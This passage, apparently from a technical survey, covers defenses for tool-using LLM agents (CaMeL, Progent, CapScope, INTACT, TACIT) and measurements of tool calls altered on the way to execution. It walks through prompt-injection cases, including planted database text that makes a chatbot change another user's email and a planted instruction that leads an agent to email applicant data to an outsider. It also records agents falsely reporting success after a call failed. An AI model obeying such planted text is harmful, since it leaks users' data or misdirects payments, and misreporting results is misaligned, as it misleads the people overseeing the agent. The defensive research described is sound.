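If the email contains an instruction to return a stranger's address, the isolated model may return that address. Constrained decoding would not prevent this, since a stranger's address has the same form as Bob's. But the program still contains only one sending step, which sends the reminder text that the planning model wrote, and the policy keeps that step from running without the user's approval.

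The records attached to each value, called *capabilities*, can also include a list of who may read that value, so a policy can stop the agent from sending private data to anyone else.

### Why CaMeL both rebuilds and checks

CaMeL is an example of rebuilding because its interpreter writes each tool call from the trusted program, and outside text never chooses a tool. Outside text may still determine values that the program leaves open, so CaMeL checks those values against a policy.

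*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that a plan alone protects only the choice and order of actions. If the plan contains a condition, an attacker may also be able to change which branch the agent takes by altering what the agent reads. Another plan-first system, f-secure, does not check the arguments of every call. *SPA* (2026) warns that f-secure may therefore still process untrusted data while executing a step from the trusted plan.

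A policy check alone would have to handle any call a misled model might make. The plan rules out most calls in advance, which leaves fewer for the policy to handle. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) estimates how much the plan and the policy each contribute on AgentDojo's banking tasks. In 97 of the 144 pairs of user task and attack, the attack needs a tool call or file that would not normally appear in a plan for the user's task. In the other 47, a plan for the user's task could also serve the attack, so protection depends on the policy or on the models' own resistance.

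### What reruns of CaMeL found

Garby and colleagues also ran CaMeL on these tasks using two newer models, both with and without its policies enabled. They ran each case up to three times. The table includes only completed runs.

| Model | Policies | User tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks that needed something outside the usual plan | Successful attacks that the plan could serve |
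|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 99 | 0 of 141 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 97 | 0 of 134 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 1 of 241 | 3 of 141 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 216 | 0 of 141 |

With the policies off, only five of 622 attacks succeeded. The policies stopped every attack but kept the agent from completing many legitimate tasks. Since the attacks were fixed and the models were fairly new, the models' own resistance may partly explain why so few attacks succeeded. Garby and colleagues were also comparing CaMeL with their own agent.

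Both successes in the first attack column involved a request to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The planning model wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file named. The file therefore controlled the agent even though the planning model had never read it.

They also found errors in how CaMeL tracks values. For example, the interpreter treated an untrusted value as trusted after a program inserted it into a longer text. CaMeL also retries failed programs in a loop outside the interpreter, where it does not track values. The guarantee therefore depends on the interpreter being correct, just as a rebuilder depends on its serializer. Garby and colleagues responded by building an interpreter with computer-checked proofs about how information flows through it.

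Other tests in 2026 also found that CaMeL provided strong security but made agents much less useful. Ma and colleagues compared ten defenses on five models. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it reduced benign utility more than any other defense on four of the models. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a small test on newly generated cases, in which attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defense, 2.5% with CaMeL, and 7.5% with another defense, PromptArmor. Utility was 27.5% with CaMeL and 90% with PromptArmor.

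Open-ended work is especially hard to plan in advance. *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a competing defense, reports that CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which the agent often has to discover what to do next. *AgentDyn* (2026) found that five defenses all made GPT-4o much less useful on this benchmark, though most had kept it useful on the older AgentDojo.

### Agents that pass requests to other agents

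CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 as an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. Each agent ran its own copy of CaMeL, without policies. The user asked the system to use Slack to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and the researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outsider.

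The database agent and the orchestrator handled the planted text as data, so their plans did not change. But the orchestrator then put the summary in a written request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions, and its planning model added a step that emailed the data to the outsider.

Their remedy is to send instructions and untrusted values through separate channels, much as a prepared statement separates a query from its values. The receiving agent's planner reads only the instructions. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. The 0.2% rate shows that the benchmark's attacks rarely exploited the gap, although the researchers' own example did.

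The separate channels reduced usefulness, but only modestly for the strongest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest that more capable models lose less usefulness under such restrictions.

### Progent's policy language

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) adds a checker between the agent and its tools and leaves the agent's planning unchanged. The checker enforces a policy, which is a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and sets conditions on the arguments. For instance, a rule might allow Slack messages only to Alice. Conditions can compare numbers, look up a value in a list or match a text pattern.

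The checker applies the rules that forbid calls before those that allow them, and blocks any call that no rule allows. When it blocks a call, it returns the reason to the agent by default, so the agent can try something else. A permitted call runs exactly as the model wrote it.

Writing a policy by hand for every request would be impractical, so a language model writes the first policy from the user's request alone. But the agent may later find that it needs other tools. For example, if the user asks it to carry out a to-do list in an email, the agent cannot know which tools it needs until it has read the list. The language model then proposes a new policy after reading text that an attacker may have written.

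Progent therefore compares the old and new policies. Let *A(P)* be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. The new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only if

*A(P′) ⊆ A(P)*,

which means that it allows nothing the old policy did not. Any other change requires approval. This is an inclusion question like those in the section on formal language theory, but the rule language is simple enough for a solver to answer it. An attacker who misleads the policy-writing model can still make it request more permissions, but cannot obtain them without approval.

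On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% while maintaining usefulness. To simulate a careless user, Shi and colleagues approved every requested expansion in this test, so the result depended on the policies the language model wrote, not on the solver's protection. The first policy alone reduced attack success to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the updates needed approval.

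In Ma and colleagues' comparison, Progent reduced benign utility by at most seven percentage points. Their adapted attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 52.4% of the time without a defense and 7.7% with Progent.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that automatic updates depend on a language model correctly filtering out malicious instructions. The solver partly reduces the second problem by detecting every expansion, but somebody still has to decide which ones to approve.

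### Separate permissions for coding agents

A single policy for a whole task can be too broad when several agents share the work. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. One sub-agent runs the tests and another edits the source code. The test output contains a planted instruction to replace a security key in a source file. A policy for the whole task has to allow edits to source files, so it would also let the sub-agent that runs the tests replace the key.

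Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, address this with CapScope, which gives each agent its own permissions:

1. Before any agent reads the project's files, a model receives the developer's request and the file names. It predicts which files and commands the task will need.
2. Ordinary code turns the prediction into an upper limit on permissions and stores it outside the models' reach.
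3. When the main agent delegates a step, it requests permissions for the sub-agent. The code grants only those within the limit.
4. Before each tool call, the code checks the permissions of the agent that made it.

The sub-agent that runs the tests has no permission to edit source files. A planted message may still lead it to attempt an edit, but the checker blocks the call.

Bouras and colleagues tested this on five small Python projects with the model qwen3.5-flash. They planted instructions in five kinds of places, including comments and test output, and ran each combination three times.

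| Permissions | Runs in which the planted action took place | Successful repairs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| One fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list barely helped because the planted actions were ordinary, such as writing to a project file. With CapScope, the model still proposed the planted action in 34 runs, so most of the protection came from the checks. Blocked agents often repeated the attempt, which helps explain the longer times. In two of the seven failed repairs, the initial prediction left out a permission the repair needed.

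All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions that the agent loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues write that an attack can still succeed if a sub-agent has broader permissions than its step requires, or if the planted text influences which permissions the main agent requests for the sub-agent.

CapScope converts file paths to a canonical form before checking them and splits compound shell commands to check each part. The shell then parses the original command again, so the protection depends, as with other checkers, on both parsers interpreting it the same way. An allowed command can also run untrusted code, as when a test program executes code from the project. Bouras and colleagues therefore recommend also running such commands in a *sandbox*, an environment that restricts what a program can reach.

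### Harmful values in permitted fields

Some tasks require the agent to take an important value from outside text. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, the agent has to get the amount and the recipient from that file. An attacker who can replace the file's contents can make the agent pay the wrong account without adding a step to the task or making the agent use a forbidden tool.

Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs, and both failures involved a file with payment instructions. The CaMeL paper reports the same attack and places it outside the threats CaMeL is meant to stop. Shi and colleagues likewise exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as a product page that manipulates an agent into choosing that product.

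The risk increases when users leave more decisions to outside text. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user's request specifies. With GPT-4o-mini and no defense, the standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases where outside text determined the action itself. In the groups of tasks where the request specified the action, it succeeded in 43% to 64% of cases.

*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) proposes deciding separately for each argument of a tool call which sources may supply it. For a sensitive argument, such as a payment's recipient, the user's request must authorize the value, and the value must come from a source allowed for that argument. If the request is unclear, it authorizes only the values written in it. These checks can also catch a wrong value that the model mistakenly took from a trusted document. The method does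 not cover harmful text in a content field, such as the body of an email to the right person, and it depends on software that correctly interprets what the user wants.

Garby and colleagues propose *endorsement*. Before the agent reads any outside text, the planning model marks the places where an untrusted value may enter a sensitive call. A reviewer can find every such exception in the plan. With Qwen3.7-plus, Randori completed 36 of 48 tasks with endorsement and 30 without, and no attack succeeded in either setting. But endorsing the contents of a payment file also lets an attacker's payment through. Without endorsement, the agent would block that attack but could not pay a genuine bill from the file either.

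Designers can also restrict the type of the value. In the map-reduce pattern, a model that answers only yes or no can wrongly classify a document as an invoice, but it cannot supply a new recipient. Typed agent programs, covered in the section on generated SQL and code, extend such restrictions to whole programs. Types offer less protection when the task needs an account number from the document, as with Bob's address.

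The remaining option is to have the user approve the call, but the CaMeL paper acknowledges the problem of user fatigue, in which people who receive too many approval requests start accepting all of them.

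## Measurements of tool calls on their way to execution

Approving a tool call is useful only if the executor runs the call that the checker or user approved. Yang and colleagues measured how often the executor fails to do so in ordinary work, with no attacker. They studied shell commands, which coding agents use constantly and which pass through several parsers.

### What counts as a faithful call

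Yang and colleagues define *intent-execution correspondence* to mean that the executed action matches the action the model's call denotes under the tool's contract. The contract is the description of the tool given to the model. For a tool described as running Bash, a common command language, the call denotes whatever Bash would do with that text. For a shell command, the action includes the program, its arguments in order, the operators that join commands, the working folder and any input.

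"Intent" here means only the action the model specified. If the model names the wrong file and the computer deletes that file, the call corresponds, even though the user wanted something else. This definition lets the researchers separate the model's mistakes from changes that happen later.

Yang and colleagues tested ten *harnesses*, the programs that run agents, and found changes at three of a shell command's five hops.

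| Hop | What happens there | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Tool serialization | The harness writes out the model's arguments | None found |
| Host wrapper | A launcher hands the command to the shell | Claude Code's Bash launch on Windows merges pairs of backslashes and cuts off long commands |
| Shell parse | The shell interprets the command | The Windows shell cmd.exe stops at the first line break |
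| Process interface | The operating system passes the arguments to a program | Windows PowerShell 5.1 drops quotation marks inside an argument |
| Target parser | The program parses its arguments | None found |

Small changes can matter. If *console.log("test")* arrives as *console.log(test)*, the program looks for a variable named *test* instead of printing the word "test".

### Recording what a hop received

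Rerunning thousands of recorded commands would be unsafe, because some delete files or change other systems. An agent's log doesn't help either, since it contains only the text the agent sent and the result that came back. Yang and colleagues therefore built probes called *witnesses*. A witness keeps the harness's normal way of starting a command but replaces the program that would execute it with one that only records what it received. For Bash, the witness is a file that Bash loads before it executes a command. For other programs, a stand-in records the list of arguments.

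The next step is to decide whether a change in the text also changed the action. In Bash, for instance, one backslash before the letter b inside double quotes means the same as two. Yang and colleagues therefore parse the sent and received texts with the receiver's parser and compare the results. The first hop that received a different action is the *first divergence*.

Two people labeled pairs of sent and received texts without seeing the method's results. The method matched the reference labels on all 115 pairs in the final sample. Plain text comparison and a language model acting as judge each reported a change in 15 of the 35 pairs whose meaning had stayed the same.

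Unlike a proof that two parsers always agree, this comparison can only find the differentials that occur in the recorded calls.

### How often calls changed

The main data set contains 47,828 shell calls that six developers at one company generated with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The calls come from 261 Windows sessions over 11 weeks.

Most commands are too simple for any hop to alter, so the study focuses on *exposed* calls. A Bash call is exposed if it contains a pair of backslashes, has at least 1,000 characters or includes a *heredoc*, a block of multi-line text inside a command. A PowerShell call is exposed if it gives an external program a fixed argument that is empty or contains a double quote, a backslash or white space. No unexposed Bash call changed when the researchers passed it through the witness.

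| Harness and shell | Exposed calls | Changed calls | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Bash | 7,491 | 902 | 12.0% |
| Claude Code, PowerShell | 2,407 | 125 | 5.2% |
| Codex, PowerShell | 2,084 | 172 | 8.3% |
| Total | 11,982 | 1,199 | 10.0% |

The changed calls made up about 2.5% of all calls in the data set but appeared in about a third of the sessions that had any exposed call.

Before the developers installed a repair, they ran 663 Bash calls in which the wrapper had merged backslashes. Of these, 535 (80.7%) performed the wrong action without reporting an error. Commands that the wrapper cut short were easier to notice, because all 11 that ran in this period failed with an error.

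The 12.0% figure should not be applied to agents in general. Two outside developers contributed Windows sessions in which only 5 of 605 and 2 of 52 exposed calls changed. On Linux, a command that the harness passes to Bash as a single argument arrived intact every time, including in 161,214 Codex calls from the outside developers. The rate for the company's own sessions is a lower bound, because the researchers replayed each call with the shortest wrapper the harness generates, and the longer wrappers in some sessions cut off more commands.

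All ten harnesses changed at least one call or test input. On Linux, these changes occurred only when the harness handled the command before Bash parsed it. For example, Terminus-2 types commands into an interactive Bash session, which can treat an exclamation mark as a reference to an earlier command and a tab as a request to complete a word. In public benchmark runs, 245 batches of keystrokes contained a tab or such an exclamation mark, and 186 of them changed.

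Tools that receive structured data can have the same problem. Yang and colleagues also tested 22 MCP servers and found that ten changed a call. One server, which fetches web pages, changed a backslash in an address to a slash and reported success.

### Errors that look like the model's fault

When a tool call is changed on its way to execution and then fails, the error message seems to be about the text the agent wrote. The company's sessions contained 426 Bash or Python parse errors. In 306 of them, the agent had written valid text and the path to execution had changed it. The agents recovered from 162 of these 306 failures by retrying, gave up on 30 after retrying, and did not retry the other 114.

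People who analyze failures from logs can make the same mistake. Yang and colleagues tried a published method in which a language model reads the whole log and decides what went wrong. The method attributed 97 of 102 failures to the agent's model, although the path to execution had caused 56 of them.

In another test, 13 models had to save a change to a program, along with a message that contained quotation marks. All 13 wrote a correct command, but PowerShell altered it on the way to execution. The intended message was saved in one of 39 runs, and in 19 runs the agent wrongly reported success.

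*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar bug in Google's Gemini CLI. The shell interprets text between backticks as a command, so it dropped that text from a message. The case is one of 255 bug reports from four agent projects in which the failure depended on a particular response from the model. The most common symptom, in 108 reports, was a wrong result without an error. Half of those 108 involved a model ignoring its instructions, so the count does not measure how often calls change in transit.

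### The effect of one added parser

In *QuoteBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of passing a command through one extra shell parser. They gave models 56 tasks that each required one Bash command, such as writing an exact text to a file. They ran each command directly, then ran the same text unescaped inside the double quotes of another shell command. Commands for remote machines often pass through an extra parser in this way.

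Across eight models, the success rate fell by 55 to 73 percentage points. Of the 415 commands that worked when run directly, only 123 still worked. Escaping the command correctly or placing it in a temporary file reproduced the original outcome in every case. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with JSON, where pasting a command into a string without escaping it reduced success by 52 to 66 points, while using a correct serializer caused no loss.

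Telling the models about the extra parser helped six of the eight. GPT-5.6-sol's success rate on the longer path rose from 30% to 91%. But when Li and colleagues ran these adapted commands directly, only 55% succeeded, compared with 95% of the original commands. A model that adapts its text to one path can therefore fail when the path changes. Fixing the problem in the harness is better, provided the harness's developers control the hop that causes it.

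Li and colleagues left out the escaping on purpose, so their results show how much damage such a mistake can do, not how common it is.

### How INTACT repairs a path

Yang and colleagues' repair tool, INTACT, uses the measurements to determine which hops of a harness change calls. It then sends each call through a channel that those hops do not parse, or refuses the call:

1. If no available channel can carry the text, INTACT refuses the call and tells the agent what did not run and why. This happens with multi-line commands under cmd.exe.
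2. If the process interface is at fault, INTACT parses the PowerShell script and writes a new one with corrected arguments.
3. If the host wrapper is at fault, INTACT puts the command in a file for the shell to load, or encodes it so that the wrapper passes it on without parsing it.
4. If the harness types into an interactive Bash session, INTACT first switches off the features that alter typed text.

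When two hops cause errors, INTACT first prepares the text for the later hop, then protects the result from the earlier hop. Serializers for nested languages need to follow the same order.

Adding more quotation marks rarely works, because the next parser may interpret them differently. Yang and colleagues introduced faults at known hops, and 30 of these changed what the program received. Putting new quotation marks around every argument fixed only three. INTACT restored 17 calls and refused the other 13, whose fault lay in the target program's own parser.

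The researchers also built a benchmark from the kinds of changes they had seen in real sessions. It compares pairs of tasks that differ in one piece of text, such as a file name with a space. Agents failed the harder version in 173 runs that contained a changed call. When the researchers replayed the agents' recorded actions with the path to execution repaired, 137 of these runs (79.2%) succeeded. None of 187 failed runs without a changed call succeeded when replayed this way, which suggests that the repair affected only the path. In 22 of the 36 runs that still failed, the cause was an action that no hop had changed. The 79.2% does not apply to agent failures in general, because the benchmark's tasks are designed to trigger changed calls.

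The benchmark also showed that one faulty hop can hide another. A PowerShell path with two faulty hops caused 69 failures. Repairing only the later hop fixed none of them, repairing only the earlier one fixed 31, and repairing both fixed all 69. A developer who tests a single hop could therefore conclude that a repair does nothing, or that a half-repaired path is sound.

In the company's own use, INTACT rerouted all 227 Claude Code calls that would otherwise have changed before execution, adding about 4 milliseconds to each. Anthropic has since fixed part of the problem. For customers on two plans, Claude Code on Windows now either delivers long Bash commands whole or refuses them with a message, according to the release notes for version 2.1.335, reprinted in Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* in December 2026. The notes do not mention merged backslashes, which caused the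 silent errors in Yang and colleagues' Bash data.

### How far INTACT is rebuilding

For most paths, INTACT delivers the model's original text through a safer channel, whereas a rebuilder would discard that text. This mainly helps checking, since the shell receives the same command that the checker examined. Yang and colleagues advise still applying permission rules to the original call. Otherwise, a rule that searches for forbidden commands would check only an instruction to load a file. The file must also stay the same between the check and execution. The section on payments discusses this condition for approved transactions.

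The PowerShell repair in step 2 rebuilds the call, but from the full language instead of a restricted description, so it doesn't limit what a script can do.

Rebuilding does not by itself prevent changes in transit, because the new text passes through the same hops. A rebuilt message with quotation marks can lose them just as the model's version can. A restricted description reduces this risk when its fields allow only simple values, such as the number of cents in the refund example. Fields for names and messages still need correct encoding or a channel that doesn't alter them.

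Structured fields also cannot correct what the model puts in them. In a small trial, Li and colleagues had models use typed operations instead of shell commands, and 11 of 36 programs failed. The most common cause was that the model copied the marks around a text in the instructions as if they were part of the text.

The evidence so far on tool calls in transit involves no attacker. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) compared validation and rebuilding under attack. It found that attackers could bypass checks when the executor still parsed the original text, whereas passing on a rebuilt call with only approved fields stopped all 7,412 test inputs.

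### Repairing malformed calls by guessing

INTACT refuses a call that it cannot deliver as written. Other agent software tries to make a malformed call usable, even if it has to guess what the model meant. Adhikari, Noorsumar and Jensen (2026), in *PDE-Agents*, describe such a procedure in a system that runs physics simulations. One family of models wrote its tool calls as ordinary text instead of using the designated field, so the software tries four methods:

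1. It parses the whole reply as JSON.
2. It looks for JSON inside a marked block of code.
3. It extracts the first passage between curly brackets.
4. It repairs JSON that breaks off early by adding closing brackets, and falls back on matching text patterns.

The software also unwraps arguments that a model has encoded as JSON twice. These steps let the same tools work with several families of models.

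The first two methods involve little guessing, but the third might pick up an example that the model wrote before the real call. The fourth is riskier still. Suppose a model is writing a refund of 15000 cents and its output stops after "150". Adding a bracket produces a valid refund of 150 cents. A schema that requires an amount would accept it, because the field contains a number. In another call, the missing part might be a condition, such as one that limits a deletion to records older than a year. A schema can catch that omission only if it requires the condition.

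Rebuilding the call afterward would not correct a wrong guess.

Strict parsing can also lead to lost data. In the experiment reported in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), the parser required each reply to be a single JSON value. Claude Haiku 4.5 often wrote prose first, and the parser rejected 309 of its replies. A parser that read only the text from the first opening bracket to the last closing one would have accepted 308 of them. Because of the rejections, the researchers had to exclude all 50 of that model's simulated worlds from this part of the study.

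Developers can also correct specific, recurring errors without guessing how to fix arbitrary ones. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes software that rewrites calls by fixed rules, for instance when a model names an argument "expression" and the tool expects "math_expression". On a benchmark of tool calls, better prompts alone raised the score by 5.8 percentage points, and prompts combined with such rules raised it by 14.2. These rules are narrower than the fallback in PDE-Agents, and a developer can review each one to decide whether the correction is safe.

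*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested two methods for handling faults in the results that tools return, not in the calls that models write. The test used 216 counting tasks with types of faults that neither method was designed for. One method answered "unknown" when a check failed, and the other tried to repair the result.

| Method | Correct answers | Wrong answers | "Unknown" |
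|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 84 | 132 | 0 |
| Refuse when a check fails | 41 | 53 | 122 |
| Repair automatically | 79 | 102 | 35 |

Automatic repair gave nearly twice as many correct answers as refusing, but also nearly twice as many wrong ones. In 49 cases, it marked a wrong repair as verified. That trade-off may be acceptable for a simulation that someone can rerun, but a payment is harder to undo, so asking the model to rewrite the call is usually safer.

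## Tests and failures with generated SQL and code

A refund call has only a few fields, but a database query or a program can express far more actions. A checker for queries or programs therefore has more to rule out, and limiting the model to a restricted description excludes more of what it could otherwise do.

### One sales question, three designs

Suppose that in December 2026 a manager asks a company's chatbot for total sales by region for last quarter. The model might write this query:

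```sql
SELECT region, SUM(amount)
FROM orders
WHERE order_date >= '2026-07-01' AND order_date < '2026-10-01'
GROUP BY region;
```

One design uses a checker that parses the query into a syntax tree, confirms that it is a single statement that only reads approved tables, and sends the original text to the database, which parses it again. The checker also needs a list of harmless functions, because a PostgreSQL query that begins with SELECT can call a function that changes data.

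Another design runs the query under a database account that can read only certain tables. The database enforces this limit using its own parse of the query, so the check doesn't rely on a second parser that might parse the query differently.

The third design uses a *semantic layer*, a fixed catalog of business terms. The company has defined each *measure*, such as total sales, and listed the groupings and filters that go with it. The model only fills in a form, for example with the measure "total sales", the grouping "region" and the period "last quarter". Trusted code looks up the terms and writes the SQL, so this design is a form of rebuilding.

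| Design | What the model can ask for | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax-tree check | Any query that fits the checker's rules | A function with side effects, a query that the database parses differently, a wrong total |
| Restricted account | Any query on data the account may read | Another person's records if the account can read them, a query that overloads the database, a wrong total |
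| Semantic layer | Combinations of listed measures, groupings and filters | The wrong measure or period, a mistake in the catalog, a group so small that it reveals one customer's purchases |

Suppose the orders table includes canceled orders, which the company does not count as sales. The query above adds them to the total. The syntax-tree check and the restricted account both allow this, because the query is a legitimate read. The semantic layer leaves canceled orders out if whoever defined "total sales" remembered to exclude them. If that person forgot, every answer that uses the measure is wrong in the same way, but the company can fix them all by changing that definition.

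The model can also pick the wrong term from a good catalog, such as "gross sales" when the manager meant sales after refunds. The form makes this mistake easier to notice, since a manager can read three business terms more easily than a query.

The catalog design is less flexible than letting a model write SQL. If the manager asks which customers stopped buying after a late delivery, the catalog may have no suitable terms, while a model that writes SQL can attempt an answer. Developers could add a field for free-form SQL to handle such questions, but that field would need the protections of the other two designs.

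### Prompt-to-SQL injection

In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) tested chatbots that run whatever SQL the model writes. They built a job-listing website with LangChain, a framework that connects models to databases and other tools. The chatbot's database account could read and change every table, so the only protection against an attacker was the model and its prompt.

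Researchers tried seven attacks on GPT-3.5, each 30 times. In three, the user simply asked the chatbot to delete a table, change a record or list a table's contents. Two others got around a prompt that forbade changing data or reading other users' data. In the last two, the attacker planted text in the database for the model to read while answering someone else's question. In one of these, the chatbot read a planted job posting and then changed another user's email address.

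Six attacks succeeded in every run. The seventh, in which planted text altered the chatbot's answer, always succeeded when the chatbot could make only one query per question and succeeded 60% of the time when it could make several. Most of the attacks also worked on the other models that could run such a chatbot reliably. GPT-4 was the most resistant, and the researchers could not reproduce the email attack on it.

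They then repeated the attacks on an online bookstore with four defenses:

| Attack | Restricted account | Rewritten query | User's data loaded in advance | Second model as guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | Stopped | – | – | – |
| Change a record | Stopped | – | – | – |
| List a table's contents | – | Stopped | Stopped | – |
| Change data despite the prompt | Stopped | – | – | – |
| Read another user's data despite the prompt | – | Stopped | Stopped | – |
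| Planted text alters an answer | – | – | – | Stopped |
| Planted text leads to a changed record | Stopped | – | – | Stopped |

The restricted account could only read data, so it stopped every attack that changed data but none that read more than it should. PostgreSQL can also limit an account to certain columns or rows, which would let developers block some of the reading attacks too. Pedro and colleagues incorrectly write that permissions apply only to whole tables.

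To rewrite a query, a program parses the model's SQL and replaces each mention of a sensitive table with a subquery that returns only the current user's records. A request for everybody's email address then returns only that user's address. Rewriting took about 2 milliseconds per query. But the program must find every mention of the table that the database would find, so two parsers must again agree. Row-level access rules inside the database restrict the records without a second parser.

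The guard was another language model that inspected each query's results before the first model read them. It added about 0.4 seconds per query, and the researchers consider it only a partial defense because planted text can fool it too.

Only the guard stopped the attack that altered an answer, because the query was harmless and the damage came from how the model used the results. A semantic layer that returns only totals and region names gives an attacker few places to plant text. It would not help with questions about free text, such as what customers say in their reviews.

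These experiments used 2023 models, simple prompts and an account with full access, so the success rates do not describe current chatbots. The database account's permissions limit a query in the same way whichever model writes it. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) revisits the attack and describes the same setup, in which a model turns plain language into SQL and the account can run any statement on any table.

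Generated code must also be unable to remove the limits placed on it. In 2025, the monitoring company Datadog reported a flaw in an example MCP server for PostgreSQL that Anthropic had published. The server put the database into a read-only mode before running the model's SQL, but it accepted several statements at once, so the SQL could end the read-only mode and then change data. A repaired copy sends the SQL as a prepared statement, which the database limits to one statement. Even in the original version, a database account without write permission would have prevented the changes.

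### Why filters on Python code keep failing

Agents also write programs, usually in Python. A developer might parse such a program into a syntax tree, check it for dangerous constructs such as opening a file, and run it if there are none.

The tree shows the names in the program's text but not what they will refer to when the program runs. In Python, every object also links to other objects. For example, a number links to its class, and a function links to the variables of the file that defined it. A program can follow these links from a harmless object to a dangerous one, or assemble a forbidden name from pieces of text while it runs.

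The open-source project RestrictedPython has offered a restricted form of the language for many years. It accepts only listed constructs and rewrites some of them, so that reading a property of an object, for instance, goes through a guard function. Its public security advisories include these:

| Year | Cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Generators, which produce values one at a time, gave access to Python's record of running functions, including functions outside the restricted code | Block the properties that lead to this record |
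| 2023 | Python's text-formatting functions could read properties of objects without going through the guard | Block those functions |
| 2025 | A fault in some Python versions let code that used a new form of error handling confuse one type of object with another | Remove support for that form |

RestrictedPython used a list of approved constructs, which Poll considers safer than a list of forbidden ones, but it failed because approved constructs could give code more access than its developers had realized. A filter for a much smaller language, such as arithmetic on named columns, would prevent most of this unintended access. CaMeL runs its restricted Python in its own interpreter, so code cannot use features that the interpreter lacks.

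### TACIT: permissions in the type of a program

A compiler for a suitable language can rule out forbidden effects before a program runs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT, an MCP server that takes Scala 3 programs from the model instead of separate tool calls.

In TACIT, a *capability* is a program value that permits an action, such as writing to a certain folder. Code can perform the action only if it has that value, and each function's type lists the capabilities the function may use. CaMeL used the term differently, for records attached to values.

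Suppose an agent has to summarize secret contracts. TACIT delivers their text in a container called "Classified". The agent's program can apply a function to the contents only if the function's type lists no capabilities. Such a function can compare two contracts, but it cannot save or send them. If the model writes a function that copies a contract to a public file, the compiler finds the file's capability in the function's type and rejects the program. The result of a permitted function stays in the container. If the program prints that result, the user sees the text, but the model receives only asterisks.

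The scheme would fail if a program could hide the capabilities it uses. TACIT therefore compiles in a "safe mode" that forbids the usual ways around Scala's types, including *reflection*, in which a program looks up other code by name as it runs. Python offers similar lookups, which is one reason Python code is so hard to filter.

TACIT is a form of checking because if a program passes, it runs as the model wrote it. However, the same compiler checks the program and translates it for execution, so the source text does not go through a second parser.

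Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a software project with a folder of secrets. They combined 12 ordinary tasks with 10 planted instructions and added 11 requests in which the user directly tried to obtain secrets. The table shows how often the agent's output contained no secrets and how many ordinary tasks the agent completed.

| Model | Secrets in the container? | Safe with planted instructions | Safe with malicious requests | Ordinary tasks completed |
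|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 100% | 82% | 83% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Yes | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | No | 97.5% | 27% | 88% |

As with Agent-C, the design should produce a perfect score if the compiler and TACIT's library contain no mistakes. The part of Scala's compiler that tracks capabilities is still experimental. The results without the container show that the protection mattered most for the model whose own resistance was weaker. Claude completed fewer tasks without the container partly because it sometimes stopped to warn the user about a planted instruction.

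Agents did at least as well when writing Scala in most of the tests. On a newer version of the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, three models had success rates 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On a set of real programming problems, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it.

### LACUNA: code that fills a gap in a program

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lets a developer place a request to a model inside a program. The developer leaves a gap, describes in words what should go there and states the type of the result. When the program reaches the gap, the model writes code to fill it. The compiler checks this code as if a person had written it there, so the code may use only the variables and tools available at that point. If the check fails, the model receives the compiler's messages and tries again.

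The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. In one example, the model should subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new number. It writes code that subtracts 50 and then returns a sentence. The compiler rejects the code because a sentence is not a number, so the balance stays at 100. Python would have subtracted the 50 before anything exposed the mistake. If code passes the check but fails halfway through, for instance because a network connection drops, LACUNA does not undo the steps that already ran.

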